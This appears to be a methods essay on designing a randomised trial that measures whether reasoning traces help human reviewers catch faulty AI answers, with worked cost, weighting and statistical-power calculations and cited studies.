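The answers should be a random sample of those reviewers would see at work, with only the model's own errors, because planted errors may be easier to spot. If one answer in ten is faulty, finding 90 faulty answers means checking about 900. Two experts spending 20 minutes each on every answer would need 600 hours in total. If they disagree, a third expert should decide. Dropping disputed answers would save time but would probably remove the hardest ones.

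Usable faults can run out quickly. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, the AI misclassified only 74 of 967 candidate emails. Six remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates and emails they suspected were mislabeled.

Another model could save the experts work by picking out suspicious answers. The experts would check all of these but only a tenth of the rest, so each fault found in the rest would have to count ten times in the results. If they found 80 faults among the suspicious answers and two among the others, those two would account for 20 of the estimated 100 faults.

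Before the trial, about 60 other reviewers should judge answers from the pool without the trace, as a pilot. If they already get 95% right, the trial isn't worth running, because even a perfect tool could add only five percentage points. The pilot also shows how long people need and how much they differ in skill.

A pilot is less reliable as a guide to single answers. Bogani and colleagues used a pilot with 134 usable participants to sort emails by difficulty, but it gave only about three judgements per email. They called an email easier if every judgement was correct, but an email that people get right 70% of the time would pass that test about one time in three.

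### Three groups

In the trial, everyone first judges the same 20 answers without the trace, which gives each person a baseline score. A computer then assigns people at random to three groups of 96, and each person judges another 40 answers. The first group sees only the answers, and the second also sees the trace. The third sees the answers with an imitation trace, which looks like a real one but contains nothing that helps people tell whether the answer is right.

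Attention checks belong before random assignment, because uneven exclusions afterwards can leave one group with more careful people than another. In Bogani and colleagues' second study, which used pictures of birds, 196 people failed an attention check, including 130 in the group without AI support and only 9 in the group with interactive explanations. The researchers then assigned the last 151 participants to specific groups to make up the numbers. The results held when only the first 400 people were analyzed.

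The comparison group has to see everything the AI normally provides except the tool. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show why in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to write hints that help people tell AI-written Reddit posts from human ones, then tested the hints in an experiment with 1,277 people and 678 texts. Accuracy was 50.2% with the text alone and 63.8% with the trained hints. People got better at recognising both kinds of text, so they weren't just calling more texts AI-written.

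But 81% of the hints for AI-written texts pointed to features that people associate with AI, so the hints partly revealed the model's verdict. No group saw the verdict by itself. Another version of the model, which the researchers had trained to classify the texts, was right 85.6% of the time, so showing people a verdict might have worked better than the hints.

### What the imitation separates

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) found that most studies compare an explanation with no explanation. It also describes a proposal to use uninformative explanations as the baseline. This baseline is useful because people may work harder or differently when they believe they are getting help. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when they had been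 told to expect poor performance. Lai and Tan's random heatmaps raised accuracy by seven points, which also suggests that an improvement over no explanation may not come from the explanation's content.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case as the imitation. Language models served as the reviewers and estimated how far off an energy forecast was. They were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with the mismatched one and 47.9% with the real one, and these differences were well within what chance could produce.

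The researchers could have a model write an imitation trace, similar in length and style to the real one, that only restates the question and describes a general approach. Human reviewers would too easily notice a trace about a different question. The researchers should then check that a model reviewer does no better with the imitation than with the answer alone.

Suppose the three groups score 75% with the answer alone, 77% with the imitation and 80% with the trace. The trace adds five points, of which about two come from extra attention, effort or confidence in the help, and three from what the trace contains. The imitation may also lower scores by wasting people's time. If the scores were 75%, 72% and 75%, the trace would beat the imitation but would be no more useful to the employer than the answer alone. The main comparison should therefore be between the trace and the answer alone.

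The researchers should tell reviewers at the start that some of them may receive unhelpful text, and tell them afterwards which version they had. The warning may weaken the imitation's effect, but reviewers who see the real trace get the same warning.

### Scoring when faults are rare

At a natural rate of one fault in ten, each reviewer's 40 answers would include only four faulty ones. The trial therefore makes half of the answers faulty. This changes how readily reviewers ought to flag, unless the scoring rule changes too. The rule that keeps the best response criterion the same is

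cost ratio in the test = cost ratio at work × (odds of a fault at work / odds of a fault in the test),

where the cost ratio is the cost of a missed fault divided by the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the employer considers a missed fault nine times as bad as a false alarm. The odds of a fault are 1 to 9 at work and 1 to 1 in the test, so the ratio in the test is 9 × 1/9, or 1. Both errors then cost the same, and the primary outcome is simply the share of correct judgements.

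Per 100 answers at work, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the total cost in units of one false alarm is

10 × 9 × (1 − H) + 90 × F.

If the trace raises hits from 70% to 76% and lowers false alarms from 20% to 16%, accuracy in the test rises from 75% to 80%, and the loss from errors at work falls from the equivalent of 45 false alarms per 100 answers to 36. If rechecking a wrongly flagged answer takes 15 minutes, this saves 135 minutes per 100 answers. Reading the traces might add a minute per answer, or 100 minutes, so the employer would break even at an improvement of about 3.7 points in test accuracy. Five points is therefore a reasonable choice for the smallest effect worth having.

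To report ordinary accuracy at work, the researchers have to reweight the judgements. Faulty answers make up 50% of the test but 10% of the work, so each judgement of a faulty answer gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, and each judgement of a sound answer gets 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. In the example, accuracy at work rises from 79% to about 83%. The unequal weights increase the sampling variance of this figure by about 64%.

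Reweighting can change a result considerably. Bogani and colleagues showed people a set of emails on which the AI was right 80% of the time, although it was right on 92% of the full test set. People who saw the features the AI had detected scored two points higher than people who saw only its verdict. The features helped mainly when the AI was wrong, so at 92% accuracy the advantage would be less than one point, by a rough calculation from the published percentages.

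Weights correct for the mix of cases but not for changes in behaviour. People who expect a fault in every second answer may check more carefully than people who expect one in ten. A small extra group that sees faults at the natural rate would show whether this effect is large.

### Pay, training and time

As Hullman and colleagues recommend, the researchers tell reviewers that half of the answers are faulty and pay them by the same rule used to score them. Reviewers gain 50 cents for each correct judgement in the main block and lose 50 cents for each wrong one, on top of a basic wage that covers any loss. Someone who guesses earns no bonus on average, while someone who is right 75% of the time earns $10. Bogani and colleagues instead gave a prize to the five most accurate people in each group, which rewards rank and gives anyone who thinks they are behind a reason to gamble.

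All reviewers need about 30 minutes of instruction and practice before the baseline block. After random assignment, the trace and imitation groups get the same 15-minute lesson on reading traces, and the remaining group spends 15 minutes studying the same examples with no traces. Otherwise, the trial might compare trained reviewers with untrained ones.

Even good training may not be enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people 20 practice trials with feedback. Afterwards, only some of those shown fully correct explanations could predict a simulated AI's decisions well above chance.

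The analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the tool. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, about a third of the people with interactive explanations never used the controls. Leaving these people out of the bird study raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86% and made its advantage over the AI's verdict alone statistically significant. But those who used the controls may simply have been more motivated, as the researchers acknowledge.

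All groups get three minutes per answer, adjusted after the pilot. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which the evidence and the AI's explanation disappeared when time ran out, and participants had to decide. A limit like this stops the trace group from doing better just by working longer. It could also make a useful but slow tool look useless, so the researchers should record how much time people take.

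The reviewers should be the kind of people who would do the job. If the employer uses both experts and laypeople, the researchers should randomise each group separately. With 96 experts and 192 laypeople, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points or more in how much the two groups benefit.

### How many reviewers and answers

The calculation needs four assumptions about how much scores vary.

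| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Skill between reviewers | 7.5 points |
| The trace's effect between reviewers | 5 points |
| The trace's effect between answers | 15 points |
| Everything else in a single judgement | 40 points |

Differences in difficulty between answers cancel out, because every answer appears equally often in each group. The 20 baseline answers have a reliability of 56 / (56 + 80), or about 0.41, so using the baseline as a covariate reduces the variance from skill from 56 to 33. With n reviewers per group, k answers per reviewer and M answers in the main pool, the squared standard error of the tool effect is

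SE² = 225 / M + (33 + 1600 / k) / n + (33 + 25 + 1600 / k) / n.

The last two terms are for the group without the trace and the group with it. With n = 96, k = 40 and M = 160, SE² is about 3.19 and the standard error is 1.79 points. Five points is then 2.8 standard errors, which gives 80% power. Some other combinations of n, k and M give the same power.

| Answers per reviewer | Answers in the pool | Reviewers per group |
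|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 141 |
| 40 | 80 | 455 |
| 40 | 120 | 131 |
| 40 | 160 | 96 |
| 40 | 320 | 69 |
| 80 | 160 | 74 |

If the pool had fewer than 71 answers, no number of reviewers would be enough. Without the baseline block, the trial would need 122 reviewers per group, or 107 if they spent the baseline time on 20 more answers in the main block. The baseline block therefore reduces the number of reviewers needed, but not by much.

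The riskiest assumption is how much the trace's effect varies between answers, because we can't estimate that from a pilot without the trace. If the effect's standard deviation across answers is 20 points instead of 15, the trial needs about 250 reviewers per group, or 113 with a pool of 240 answers. A second small pilot with the trace would help, but adding answers is better protection against a wrong assumption.

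These numbers are large for the field but realistic. The main block of this trial has 11,520 decisions, and Shu and colleagues collected 14,789. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found by simulation that typical human evaluations of generated text would often miss an effect of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, unless ten or more people rated each of 100 items. In this trial, 24 people in each group judge each of the 160 answers.

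### Fixing the analysis

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish the outcome, the five-point threshold and the statistical model. The model is a mixed-effects logistic regression with the baseline score as a covariate, random intercepts for reviewers and answers, and random slopes across answers for the trace and the imitation. They report the effect in percentage points, with hits, false alarms, sensitivity and response criterion as secondary outcomes.

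The analysts first compare the trace with the answer alone. They compare it with the imitation only if the first result is significant. This order keeps the risk of any false positive at 5% without a correction for multiple comparisons. But if the imitation accounts for two of the five points, the trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting the other three. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 290 reviewers per group and 400 answers.

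A null result would also be informative. If the trace has no effect, the trial has about a 75% chance of ruling out both a benefit and a harm of five points.

Reporting standards for clinical AI fit this kind of trial well. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers state which version of the AI they used, what skills its users need and how they analysed its errors. Researchers testing an oversight tool should also list which faults reviewers missed with the trace and which they missed without it.

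### A later test

Four weeks later, reviewers return to judge 20 answers without the trace and then 20 in their original condition, all from the part of the pool they haven't seen. The first set shows whether using the trace has made them better or worse at working without it. The second shows whether any benefit of the trace lasts after the novelty wears off. If 70% return and the reasons for dropping out don't differ between groups, each set can detect an effect of about six points. An employer running the trial with its own staff could leave the trace in place for those four weeks, which would test lasting effects better.

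### When experts are few

A trial of fraud analysts or doctors may never find 288 participants; Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had only five professional analysts. The most efficient alternative is a repeated crossover, in which each expert alternates between sessions with and without the trace. If each expert judges all 160 answers, half of them with the trace, 37 experts could detect a five-point effect under the same assumptions, and 12 could detect an effect of a little over seven points. However, each would spend up to eight hours reviewing, and what they learn from the trace might carry over into sessions without it.

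Several organisations could pool their experts by running the same protocol on the same cases. For *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 clinicians from hospitals in Beijing and elsewhere in China. Each diagnosed 25 patients from voice recordings and other information, then reconsidered the same patients one or two weeks later with an AI's assessment. Accuracy rose 7.0 points (95% interval 1.7 to 13.5), from 49.8% to 56.8%.

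The interval comes from resampling both clinicians and patients, and corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.02. Hou and colleagues also report p < 0.001, but from a model with only random intercepts, which probably overstates the certainty. No group reconsidered the cases without the AI, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look, as the researchers acknowledge. A pooled trial with few experts still needs such a control group.

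Bayesian analysis combines the data with a stated prior belief and gives the probability that the effect exceeds any chosen size. Suppose 12 experts in a crossover gain six points, with a standard error of 2.6. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of five points, the best estimate becomes 4.7 points. The trace then has about a 98% chance of helping at all, but only a 45% chance of helping by at least five points. An employer can use figures like these, although they depend on the prior.

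Bayesian methods don't make a small study precise. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimated that, with 25 participants, its interval for one outcome would fall entirely outside the range of negligible effects only 41% of the time.

The remaining option is to make a narrower claim. If the 12 experts are the employer's whole team, the employer may only want to know whether the trace helps them on new answers. Variation in the effect between experts then no longer adds to the uncertainty, and the crossover can detect an effect of about six points. The result would be weak evidence about whether the trace helps people the employer hires later.
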